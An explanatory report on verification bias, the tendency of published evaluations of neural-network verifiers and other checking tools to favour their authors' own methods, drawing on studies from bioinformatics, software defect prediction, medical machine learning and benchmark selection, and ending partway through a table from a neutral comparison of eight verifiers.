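# Verification bias in research on AI-enabled systems: when published results favour the methods their authors develop

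## What is verification bias, and what is being verified?

Researchers who build a tool for checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems are usually also the first to evaluate it. For example, a team might write a verifier, a program that tries to prove or disprove that a system such as a neural network satisfies a stated property. The team picks the networks, properties and time limit, runs its verifier and a few downloaded rivals on its own computers, and reports that its program solved the most problems. Every number it reports may be correct, but the team made all the decisions behind those numbers while knowing which program it hoped would win.

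In this report, verification bias means that published evaluations of methods for checking AI systems tend to favour the method their authors developed. This is not an established use of the term. The definition covers both deliberate choices, such as dropping the problems on which one's own tool lost, and unintended ones. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) describes a typical unintended case, in which researchers tend to accept a poor result from a competing method but would search stubbornly for a programming error if their own method had produced it.

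### The older meaning in medicine

Verification bias has a different meaning in medical statistics. It arises there when the result of a diagnostic test affects whether a patient receives the reference test, the more trustworthy procedure used to establish whether the disease is present. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

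Suppose 1,000 men take the blood test and 100 of them have cancer. The test is positive for 60 of the men with cancer and 90 of the 900 healthy men. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is 60 per cent, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 90 per cent. If every man with a positive result then has a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others does, the biopsies confirm the 60 detected cancers and find only 4 of the 40 missed ones. Sensitivity then appears to be 60 out of 64, or 94 per cent, and specificity appears to be 81 out of 171, or 47 per cent. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this partial verification bias, and uses the term differential verification bias when some patients receive a different reference test from the rest.

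Verification bias in AI research arises because the people designing a comparison have a stake in its outcome, whereas the medical problem comes from gaps in the reference data.

### Related terms in other fields

The same problem has other names in other fields. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) describes it in computational systems biology, where referees and journals require researchers to compare their own algorithms with other people's and so force them to be "judge, jury and executioner". A Simply Statistics blog post with the same title (2011) recalls a meeting on short-read alignment, the task of matching small fragments of DNA to a reference genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger sensibly concluded that Bowtie was the best of them, since no speaker had a reason to favour it.

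Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, prefer the term "optimistic bias", meaning that authors often oversell a new method's performance, intentionally or not. In the field they surveyed, new methods outperformed older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but in only about 64 per cent of later comparisons by other people. Verification bias is optimistic bias in the checking of AI systems.

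"Researcher bias" is a looser term than verification bias. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, pooled 42 studies of programs that predict which parts of software contain faults, and found that the results depended more on which group did the work than on which learning algorithm it used. A later re-analysis argued that the effect was weaker, because research groups also differed in the data they used. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes, in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the re-analysis covered only 21 per cent of their original data. Whatever its size, an effect of this kind need not favour a group's own tool, since groups differ in skill as well as in preference.

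Publication bias is the greater chance that favourable results are published. It operates later than verification bias, by selecting among finished studies, so it could fill journals with methods that outperformed their rivals even if every team ran a fair comparison.

### AI-enabled systems and how people check them

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines an AI-enabled system as a computer system that uses AI techniques for tasks such as analysing images, making predictions, controlling a vehicle or processing language. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", which ordinary software testing can handle. Systems that learn from examples are harder to test. A learned model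 may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no straightforward interpretation, and a small change in its input can alter its output. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Engineers verify systems in several ways.

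The most demanding form of verification is formal proof, which uses logic or mathematics to establish that a property holds for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. It requires an exact statement of the property and is hard to apply to large systems. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 result in which a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. When a system is too complex for direct proof, engineers can prove the property for a simplified model of it, but the conclusion applies to the real system only as far as the model represents it accurately.

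A second approach, falsification, searches for failures instead. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, review methods that treat the system as a black box and try to find disturbances that make it fail, find its most likely failure, or estimate the probability that it fails. One failure is enough to refute a claim of safety, but if the search finds none, the claim is still unproven, and how much the result supports it depends on how good the search was.

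Such searches mostly run in simulation, because real-world trials can be dangerous while a system is still in development. Simulation also lets testers try far more scenarios than live trials do. However, simulations are not fully realistic, and a learned model may react to a feature of the real environment that the simulator lacks and that no human would think relevant.

The remaining method is empirical testing, which means running the system on collected data or in the field and counting errors. It requires the fewest assumptions but is impractical when failures are rare. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive about three million hours without an accident. A hundred vehicles running day and night would need more than three years to do this,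 and the system would be on the road unverified throughout that time.

### Local robustness

Much of the work on neural-network verification concerns one property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input close to x. In symbols, for a network f and a distance ε (epsilon):

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the label the network assigns to x, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. For images, researchers commonly measure distance by the largest change in any single pixel, so ε limits how much brighter or darker each pixel may become.

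Suppose a toy image has two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A very simple network computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and answers "cat" if s is above zero and "dog" otherwise. For the original image, s = 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the label is "cat". With ε = 0.05, the permitted change that lowers s the most is to darken the first pixel to 0.55 and brighten the second to 0.45, which gives s = 1.10 − 1.35 + 0.5 = 0.25. The score is still positive, so this one calculation proves the property for every image in the neighbourhood. With ε = 0.12, the worst case is the image (0.48, 0.52), where s = −0.10 and the label flips to "dog". This image is a counterexample, a concrete input for which the property fails. In general, the lowest score is 0.5 − 5ε, so the property can be proved for any ε below 0.1.

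Real networks are much harder to verify. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey. If every pixel may move by two levels, even a fully black pixel has three permitted values, so the neighbourhood contains at least 3⁷⁸⁴ images, more than 10³⁷⁴, which is too many to test. No one can read the worst case off the weights either, because the network passes the image through many layers of non-linear functions. Many verifiers therefore compute a range certain to contain every score the network can produce in the neighbourhood. If the whole range lies above zero, the property holds. If the range straddles zero, the verifier can split the neighbourhood into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

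Local robustness means only that a network gives the same label to one chosen image and to all images sufficiently close to it, even if that label is wrong.

### The parts of a comparison

To compare verifiers, researchers need problems in a common form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. An instance might be a digit classifier, a single image with its ε, and a limit of a few minutes. A benchmark is a fixed set of related instances, such as the same classifier with 100 different images. On each instance, a verifier can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or end without an answer because it ran out of time or could not decide.

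The metric is the number researchers use to judge performance, such as instances solved or average running time. A baseline is an existing or simple method used for comparison. Tuning a method means adjusting its settings to do well on particular problems. The introducing paper is the one in which a method's authors first present and evaluate it. The same authors normally choose the benchmark, metric, baselines and settings for that evaluation.

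Soundness and completeness are properties of the verifier itself. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every instance of the kind it accepts, with either a proof or a valid counterexample. Neither property is much use alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, since it never reports a proof. A complete verifier may need centuries for a large network, and under a five-minute limit it will score no better than an incomplete verifier that also fails to finish. An unsound verifier can score well on the number of instances solved, because false proofs count as much as true ones unless somebody catches them. Catching them is difficult, since the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the tools, is usually missing.

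### What would count as a neutral comparison

Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for calling a comparison neutral. The paper's main purpose must be to compare methods, which excludes papers that introduce a new one. Its authors should be reasonably neutral; someone who published a competing method six months earlier is less neutral than someone who has used several of the methods in consulting work. They should also choose the evaluation criteria, methods and data sets on rational grounds, for instance by including methods that are popular in practice and data sets that represent the field.

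The second condition concerns competence as well as loyalty. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) point out in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* that a team with a strong background in one technique will probably use it more skilfully than the others, even if nobody on the team invented it. To be neutral, a team must therefore also know the competing methods about equally well.

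The first condition is strict, and some researchers relax it. Suppose a paper introduces method C and compares it with the older methods A and B. Buchka and colleagues count the paper as neutral between A and B, because its authors have no stake in which of the two performs better. Boulesteix and colleagues are more wary, because people busy with a new method may give all the older ones too little attention. Both positions are reasonable. The looser rule makes many more comparisons available for study, and although careless handling of A and B makes both look worse next to C, it adds error to the comparison between them without obviously favouring either.

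### Why inflated results matter more for safety tools

An exaggerated claim about an ordinary predictor, such as a program that forecasts sales, tends to come to light in use, when the owner sees the forecasts miss. A tool for checking safety, however, is used before the system goes into service, and people rely on its output when they decide to stop looking for faults. Leahy and colleagues describe verification as the process that establishes justified confidence in a system, so an error in judging the tool carries over into that confidence.

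The harm from exaggerated results depends on the tool. If a verifier is sound and only its speed has been exaggerated, engineers who adopt it will get more timeouts than they expected, but no false proofs. The danger is greater with tools that search for failures, because engineers are reassured when the search finds nothing. Suppose one system in five has a serious fault, and a search tool that raises no false alarms is reported to find the fault in 95 per cent of faulty systems. At that rate, a system that passes has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being faulty. If the tool in fact finds only 60 per cent, the chance is about 9 per cent, more than seven times what the engineers believe, and they could not discover this from the test output.

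## How much better do methods look when their own authors test them?

The most direct way to measure verification bias would be to compare how each verifier performed against its rivals in the paper that introduced it with how it performed against the same rivals when other people ran the test. Researchers have made comparisons of this kind, or cruder ones, in genetics, machine learning, software engineering and medicine. None of the measurements below covers neural-network verifiers. The closest field is software defect prediction, where researchers also build tools that look for faults in programs. The effect in AI verification could be larger or smaller than in these fields.

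### The same pairs of methods in different hands

Buchka and colleagues studied programs that correct raw data from the HumanMethylation450K BeadChip so that biologists can analyse it. This laboratory chip measures methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Research groups have published dozens of these programs, and other researchers have since compared many of them again, so the early claims can be checked.

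The team extracted 19 pairs of methods from 27 relevant papers. Each pair had been compared in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7 per cent) in the introducing papers and 49.5 of 77 (64.3 per cent) in the later ones, with a tie counting as half a win.

Comparing the same pairs of methods in both kinds of paper rules out some explanations that don't involve bias. If the team had compared all introducing papers with all neutral ones, the introducing papers might have contained weaker rivals, and the gap would partly have reflected the choice of rival. Instead, each pair acts as its own control, because the rival is the same in both kinds of paper and so is the newer method. If newer methods really are better on average, that advantage raises both percentages and cannot explain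 the difference between them.

The control is not perfect. Each pair counts once among the 19 introducing comparisons but about four times, on average, among the 77 later ones, so pairs that many people re-tested weigh more in the second figure. If the newer method was weak in those pairs, 64.3 per cent understates how well new methods did in general.

Even so, the newer methods' 64.3 per cent win rate in neutral comparisons suggests real progress, because methods no better than the old ones should win only about half. Measured from that 50 per cent mark, the newer methods had an advantage of 44.7 percentage points when their own authors tested them and 14.3 points when other people did, so about a third of the apparent advantage remained in neutral tests. However, Buchka and colleagues did not record the margins, and a method can win often by a trivial margin.

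The first analysis used only each paper's overall ranking, but many papers contain several substudies that test different aspects of the methods. They therefore repeated the count with every substudy counted separately, which gave 28 pairs. The newer method won 136.5 of 164 substudies in introducing papers (83.2 per cent) and 408.5 of 667 in neutral ones (61.2 per cent), so its advantage over 50 per cent in neutral papers was again about a third of that in introducing papers. Within the introducing papers, its win rate was 94.7 per cent by overall ranking but 83.2 per cent by substudy, which shows that authors do publish individual results in which their method loses. A reader who studies the separate tables therefore gets a less flattering picture than one who relies on the overall ranking.

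Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative and admit several weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced new methods and expected those methods to do well there, which could have biased his reading of unclear graphs. Papers often used the methods within different sequences of processing steps, and the programs changed between versions. The team also could not confirm that the supposedly neutral authors had no personal ties to a method.

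They also gave no confidence intervals. The usual formulas assume independent observations, but one paper supplied results for several pairs and one method appeared in several pairs. The omission matters because there were few introducing comparisons. If the newer method had lost in three more of them, the first figure would have been 79 per cent. An unblinded reader might have misjudged a few graphs, but that alone seems unlikely to have produced a difference of 30 percentage points.

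A harder problem is that the gap mixes verification bias with publication bias. Suppose every team tested its new method fairly but published only when the method won. Some of those wins would be partly luck, such as a data set that happened to suit the method. Later tests would not repeat that luck, so the new methods would win less often even though no team had favoured its own. The later papers may also have used kinds of data that the original authors never considered. The study shows that readers should discount the results in papers that introduce a method, but it cannot show how much of the discount is due to the authors' choices.

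### Counting winners in introducing papers

Two earlier surveys counted how often authors reported that their own method performed best, but did not check how those methods performed in later papers. Norel and colleagues examined 57 papers in which researchers assessed methods they had developed. No researchers in these papers presented their own method as good but not the best. Norel and colleagues blame much of this on selective reporting, in which authors show the niche where their method excels, sometimes without meaning to.

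Boulesteix and colleagues looked at articles on supervised classification, a topic in their own area of expertise. In supervised classification, a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. They screened the titles of 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven leading journals of bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. After exclusions, they had 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

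All 43 introducing papers placed the new method among the winners. By contrast, 5 of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner at all. But the surveyors used a generous definition of winning, with three grades:

- The new method is more accurate than its rivals in general.
- It is about as accurate as its rivals but has some other advantage, such as speed, or does better in certain cases.
- It performs about as well as its rivals, and the authors point to no specific advantage.

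The three grades were about equally common. None of the 43 papers that introduced a method reported that it did worse than existing ones, but only a little over a third claimed general superiority, and roughly another third claimed no more than parity.

The median comparison was also small, with five data sets, six methods and two measures of accuracy. With so few data sets, a method can look good by chance. If two methods are equally good and each data set is a fair coin toss between them, the new one has a 6/32 chance, or about 19 per cent, of winning on at least four of the five. If its authors try three variants that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them wins on four or more rises to 46 per cent. Variants of one method tested on the same data are not independent, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, most of the papers in the survey that introduced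 a method presented several variants, and nobody knows how many others their authors tried and dropped.

The survey covered only papers with real data. Authors have even more freedom with simulated data, since they write the simulation themselves. The Simply Statistics blogger thought the practice of adjusting simulations to suit one's own method was widespread in statistics.

Neither survey can show that the winning methods were worse than their authors reported, because publication bias alone could also produce only winners. Boulesteix and colleagues describe a case they admit is exaggerated. Ten teams have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees an improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it does well on the data at hand. Readers then find two favourable papers and no unfavourable ones, although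 only the tenth team's result comes from favouring its own method.

The surveys also share a selection problem with Buchka's study. Boulesteix and colleagues picked journals and a topic they knew, and used their own judgement to sort the papers into grades. They expect similar patterns elsewhere but did not test this. The surveys do show that when a paper introduces a method and reports that it performed at least as well as the others, readers learn almost nothing from that result, because such papers almost never report anything else.

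### The dispute over software defect prediction

Software defect prediction uses machine learning to estimate which parts of a program contain faults, so that testers can look there first. Researchers train an algorithm on measurements of code from past projects, such as size and complexity, then check its predictions on other code. By 2010 researchers had produced at least 208 studies but had not agreed on which algorithm worked best.

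Shepperd and colleagues wanted to know why the results varied so much. They pooled 600 results from the 42 studies that reported enough detail, and sorted the researchers into 23 groups by linking everyone who had written a paper together. Because the studies reported performance in different ways, the team recalculated every result as a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

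MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of parts the algorithm correctly and wrongly flags as faulty. TN and FN are the numbers it correctly and wrongly passes as sound. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guesses.

Suppose a program has 100 parts, 20 of them faulty, and an algorithm flags 20 parts, of which 10 are faulty. It classifies 80 of the 100 parts correctly. An algorithm that flagged nothing would also classify 80 correctly, so accuracy doesn't reflect the faults the first one found. The MCC is (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 600/1,600, or 0.375. This is fairly typical for the field, as the median of the 600 results was 0.305, and many were close to zero or negative.

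The researchers then used analysis of variance to divide the spread in the results into shares associated with the research group, the data set, the kind of code measurement and the learning algorithm. The table shows each factor's share when it is analysed alone and when all four are included in one model.

| Factor | Alone | In the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
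| Data set | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Code measurements | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Learning algorithm | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Group and algorithm in combination | – | 6.6% |
| Group and data set in combination | – | 1.0% |
| Unexplained | – | 43.6% |

In the combined model, the research group accounts for 31 per cent of the spread and the algorithm for 1.3 per cent, although nearly all the studies were designed to compare algorithms.

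Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that the effect of the research group is hard to separate from the effects of the other factors, because groups tend to reuse the same data and measurements from one study to the next. Thirteen of the 23 groups had worked with only one family of data sets. If one group uses only data from NASA projects and another uses only data from the Eclipse programming environment, no analysis can show whether their results differ because of the people or the data. They measured the overlap with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found values of 0.65 between group and code measurements and 0.56 between group and data set.

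Entanglement matters because this form of analysis adds the factors one at a time. The first factor receives all the variation it can account for, including any it shares with later factors, and each later factor receives only what is left. Shepperd and colleagues entered the factors from largest to smallest, which is common practice. But when analysed alone, group accounted for 31.01 per cent of the variation and data set for 31.00 per cent, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points decided which of the two came first. The objectors fitted the model in all 24 possible orders, on 1,000 random resamples of the data for each, and found that group and data set tended to receive their largest shares when they entered early.

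The published shares are enough to work out what the reverse order would give. Group and data set together account for 31.0 + 11.2 = 42.2 per cent of the spread. If the data set is entered first, it accounts for 31.0 per cent, which leaves only 11.2 per cent for the group. About 20 per cent of the spread is common to the two factors, and the analysis cannot assign it to either. At most 31 per cent of the spread in this comparison can therefore be attributed to the group, including 11 percentage points that the data set cannot account for.

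The same reasoning applies to the algorithm's tiny share, because the algorithm entered the model last, after any variation it shared with the other factors had been attributed to them. On its own, it accounts for 8.2 per cent. When each factor is considered alone, the group's share is about four times the algorithm's, a large difference but much smaller than 31 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

To separate these factors, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues kept only the results from Eclipse data, which limited variation in the data set. Because research group and code measurements still overlapped, they fitted two separate models. The model with code measurements and algorithm accounted for 36 per cent of the spread in results, and the model with group and algorithm accounted for 19 per cent, both adjusted for the number of factors. They concluded that the group's apparent influence had more to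 do with its habit of reusing data and measurements.

Shepperd and colleagues, the original team, replied that the Eclipse results made up only 126 of the 600, or 21 per cent, and came from 7 of the 23 research groups. In their similar analysis of the NASA data, which supplied 351 results from 14 groups, the research group accounted for 21.2 per cent of the spread and the algorithm for 4.9 per cent. In their own analysis of the Eclipse data, the research group accounted for 3.6 per cent, code measurements for 17.8 per cent and the algorithm for 2.4 per cent, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero.

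The objectors avoided the NASA results because many groups had used the same kind of code measurement throughout, so those results could not show the influence of measurements. The reply used them to compare groups with algorithms, and for that purpose the uniformity is an advantage because it removes another rival explanation. The NASA subset is also nearly three times as large. The reply is therefore stronger on this narrower question, but it does not settle the matter, because the NASA family contains several data sets, and groups may have chosen different ones or prepared them differently.

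The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one, that results differ substantially between research groups, usually by more than they differ between algorithms. At least part of this difference remains within one family of data, but how much comes from the people themselves is unknown. Shepperd and colleagues accept this in their reply and describe the research group as a likely stand-in for other factors, such as expertise and preferred ways of analysing data. They add, reasonably, that researchers control most of these factors.

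Verification bias would show up as particular groups getting unusually good results from particular algorithms, and the table lists that combination separately. The headline share for research groups is the wrong measure because a group that gets high scores from every algorithm, perhaps because it prepares its data well, adds to that share without favouring any method. Which algorithm looked best did depend partly on who was using it, as the combination of group and algorithm accounts for 6.6 per cent of the spread in the full data and 7.8 per cent in the NASA subset. In both cases this is more than the algorithm contributes in the same model.

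Even this evidence is only indirect, because the analysis did not record whether a group had invented the algorithm it did well with, and most of the algorithms were standard ones such as decision trees and regression. Greater familiarity with an algorithm could produce the same pattern. In *How Do I Know Whether to Trust a Research Result?*, a later article for practitioners, Shepperd suggests unequal expertise, comparisons between highly optimised and standard versions of algorithms, and selective reporting as contributory causes, but acknowledges that this is partly speculation. He also cites work by Magne Jørgensen and colleagues, who found statistically significant results in software engineering experiments about twice as often as their model predicted. That finding supports selective reporting more directly than the division of variance does, but it too concerns experiments in general,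 not authors testing their own tools.

### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

None of the studies so far separates the inflation that happens during development from the inflation that comes from publishing only good results. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025) try to model both in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*. They start with medical research in which teams train programs to recognise conditions such as Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia from brain scans or speech recordings. Published studies with more patients tend to report lower accuracy, even though learning from more patients should make a program more accurate, or at least no less accurate.

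Their explanation has two parts. First, during development, a team repeatedly tests and changes a program using the same patients. This gradually overfits the program to those patients' peculiarities, so its measured accuracy rises above what it would achieve on new patients. Second, the team publishes only if the result looks good enough. Both effects are stronger in small samples, where peculiarities and luck influence the result more.

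In the model, a team with n patients measures an accuracy of

yₙ = A + a·nᵇ + wₙ

The first two terms give the program's true accuracy. A is the limit that it approaches as the sample grows, and since a and b are both negative, a·nᵇ is a shortfall that shrinks with more patients. The last term, wₙ, is a random error. Its average is z/√n, which represents overfitting, and its standard deviation is c/√n, which represents luck. A team publishes only if yₙ reaches a threshold. The average published accuracy is then

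A + a·nᵇ + z/√n + (c/√n)·ψ

where ψ is the average amount, in standard deviations, by which the results that pass the threshold exceed the average of all results.

One of the paper's simulated problems uses A = 0.78, a = −1.24, b = −0.76, z = 0.45 and c = 0.50. For illustration, suppose that teams publish only accuracies of at least 80 per cent. With 100 patients, the true accuracy is 74.3 per cent. Overfitting adds 4.5 percentage points and selection adds another 4.8, so the average published figure is 83.6 per cent. With 1,000 patients, the true accuracy is 77.3 per cent, overfitting adds 1.4 points and selection adds 2.1, so the average published figure is 80.9 per cent. The programs therefore appear to get worse by nearly three points in the literature when they have actually improved by three.

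Saidi and colleagues then estimate the true curve from the published figures alone. They first tried this on artificial data from the model itself, which is an easy test. For a harder test, they simulated 20 teams that made the common mistake of choosing which features of the data to use before setting aside test data. Only results above a threshold counted as published. In both tests, the estimated curve was close to the true one.

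Next they applied the method to real studies of brain disorders. In the Alzheimer's literature, the great majority of published accuracies were above the range the corrected curve allowed. To check the corrections, they looked for large studies published later, in which overfitting and luck should matter less. They found three, all based on brain scans.

| Condition | Corrected limit (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size of that study |
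|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

Two of the three later results fall inside the intervals. This supports the method only modestly, because the intervals are 11 and 12 percentage points wide and the schizophrenia result lies near the top of its range. The autism result is well below its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the program in that study had room for improvement. That is possible, but the correction may equally have left the estimate too high. With three cases and deviations in both directions, the method does not yet reliably show how much to lower a published accuracy.

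The model also makes assumptions that real publishing may not meet. It assumes a strict cut-off for publication, but editors and authors sometimes accept weak results. The team had to discard the lowest published accuracies as outliers to make the data fit. The model covers only overfitting that fades as samples grow, but some errors persist in larger samples, such as those caused by a variable that reveals the answer. Larger medical studies also often recruit more varied patients, which could lower accuracy even without bias.

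The model applies most directly to AI verification in its treatment of repeated testing, since developers of a verifier also run it repeatedly on the same benchmark while they change its settings. Earlier theoretical work, on which Saidi and colleagues draw, found that the possible inflation from reusing a test set grows roughly with √(t/n), where t is the number of times a team reuses it and n is the number of cases. If that relation holds for verifiers, the possible inflation is about three times as large for a team that develops its tool on 100 instances as for one that uses 1,000, given the same number of runs. But the relation assumes that the instances are a random sample of the problems of interest, and the developers of a verifier usually choose them.

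## How can the choice of benchmarks favour a tool?

Suppose researchers can choose from 20 public benchmarks, and two verifiers, A and B, are equally good, so that each benchmark is a coin toss between them. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, A wins fewer than four benchmarks in 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351. The chance that A wins at least four is therefore 1 − 1,351/1,048,576, or about 99.9 per cent. A's developers can nearly always publish a table in which their tool wins four out of four, and so can B's, so two papers could report opposite results even if every number in both were correct.

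If A's developers had named their four benchmarks before running anything, the chance of winning all four would have been 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can even make an inferior tool look good. A verifier with a 30 per cent chance of winning each benchmark has a 0.8 per cent chance of winning four named in advance, but an 89 per cent chance of winning at least four of the 20.

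Results on real benchmarks are not independent, because many benchmarks share images or network designs. A tool that wins on one will often win on similar ones. Developers who know which kind of problem suits their tool can therefore pick favourable benchmarks before seeing any results, perhaps without realising it.

### Two demonstrations on time series

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) describe a public collection of labelled time series that they maintain for testing classification programs. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace or monthly sales. To show what selective reporting can do, the researchers wrote a passage from an imaginary paper about a new method called FQT. Both FQT and the baseline give each series the label of the most similar series in the training data, and they differ only in how they measure similarity.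 In the imaginary paper, FQT's error rate is between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points lower than the baseline's on each of the 20 data sets.

The numbers are real, but FQT, short for "First Quarter Truncation", just discards the first quarter of every series and then applies the baseline. It reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 data sets then in the archive. The losses were generally larger than the gains, and on one data set the error rate rose by 23 points.

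A real paper would have had to explain the method, and readers would have seen that it was crude. However, Dau and colleagues point out that many algorithms that are more sophisticated also do slightly better on a few data sets and much worse on most, and that authors could make these sound plausible. They quote published papers that used 22 or 48 of the archive's data sets without explaining the choice. They do not accuse anyone of cheating, but they object that an outsider cannot tell a fair selection from a biased one. For several years the archive gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on every data set, and some still tested on a subset.

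In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Roque, Soares and colleagues measured how much the choice of data sets can favour a method. They ran 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on 13 widely used data sets. They then ranked the methods on different subsets of these data sets and counted how many came first, or in the top three, on at least one subset of a given size.

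| Data sets in the subset | Methods that could be presented as the best | Methods that could be presented as among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Papers in this field typically use three to six data sets. By choosing which four to use, researchers could truthfully have reported any one of six of the 13 methods as the best. Two deep-learning methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set, yet Informer could be presented as the best on as many as five data sets and TCN on six. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six data sets instead of three reduces the risk of identifying the wrong method as the best by about 40 per cent.

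These percentages describe only what authors could do. The count includes a method if it comes first in even one of the hundreds of ways to choose four data sets from 13. Still, several methods can look best on some small selection, so a win on a few data sets is weak evidence unless readers know how the authors chose them.

### Why different problems suit different verifiers

Verifiers search for proofs in different ways, so a feature of an instance that hardly affects one verifier can make another fail. One such feature is the number of inputs. If a verifier splits a neighbourhood by halving the range of every input once, a network with five inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller problems, whereas a digit classifier with 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴. A benchmark of networks with few inputs therefore favours tools that split inputs.

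Other verifiers split on the network's neurons instead. In many networks, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). If the sum has the same sign for every permitted input, the verifier has only one case to consider. If the sum can have either sign, the neuron is unstable and the verifier may have to examine both cases. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so larger networks and larger values of ε tend to be harder for these verifiers.

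A benchmark can also favour a tool through its networks' activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's sum into its output. ReLU consists of two straight lines, and a verifier written for those two cases needs further work to handle the smooth curves of other common functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, a limitation that a benchmark with only ReLU networks does not reveal.

In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) varied such features one at a time to test their effect on tools that verify deep neural networks (DNNs). Changing the number of inputs altered how many instances a verifier called BaB could settle, but not how many Reluplex could. Enlarging the region covered by the property slowed Reluplex but not a third tool, Neurify. Even retraining the same network from different random starting values changed how many properties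 a fourth tool, Planet, could settle. The team was looking for cases in which a feature made a difference, so the experiments show that these effects exist but not how common they are.

The share of properties that hold also affects the outcome. A search can sometimes show that a property is false in seconds by finding a counterexample, but showing that a property is true requires a proof. A benchmark with many false properties therefore mostly tests the search for counterexamples, even though its results are reported as verification results.

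### A neutral comparison of eight verifiers

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 networks taken from earlier research. Of these, 41 classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 38 classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. They tested local robustness for 100 images per network, with a limit of one hour per instance. Five verifiers ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) and three on graphics processors (GPUs).

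The comparison was neutral in the main respects. Its purpose was to compare existing tools, none of the eight verifiers was the team's own, and the team selected them by stated rules, such as a top-five place in a recent competition. The researchers did have some stake in the result, though, because three of the four had already published work on running several solvers in parallel, which helps only if the solvers have different strengths.

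The table gives the number of instances each verifier solved, out of 2,500 for each image collection, on ReLU networks with ε = 0.012.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
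| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

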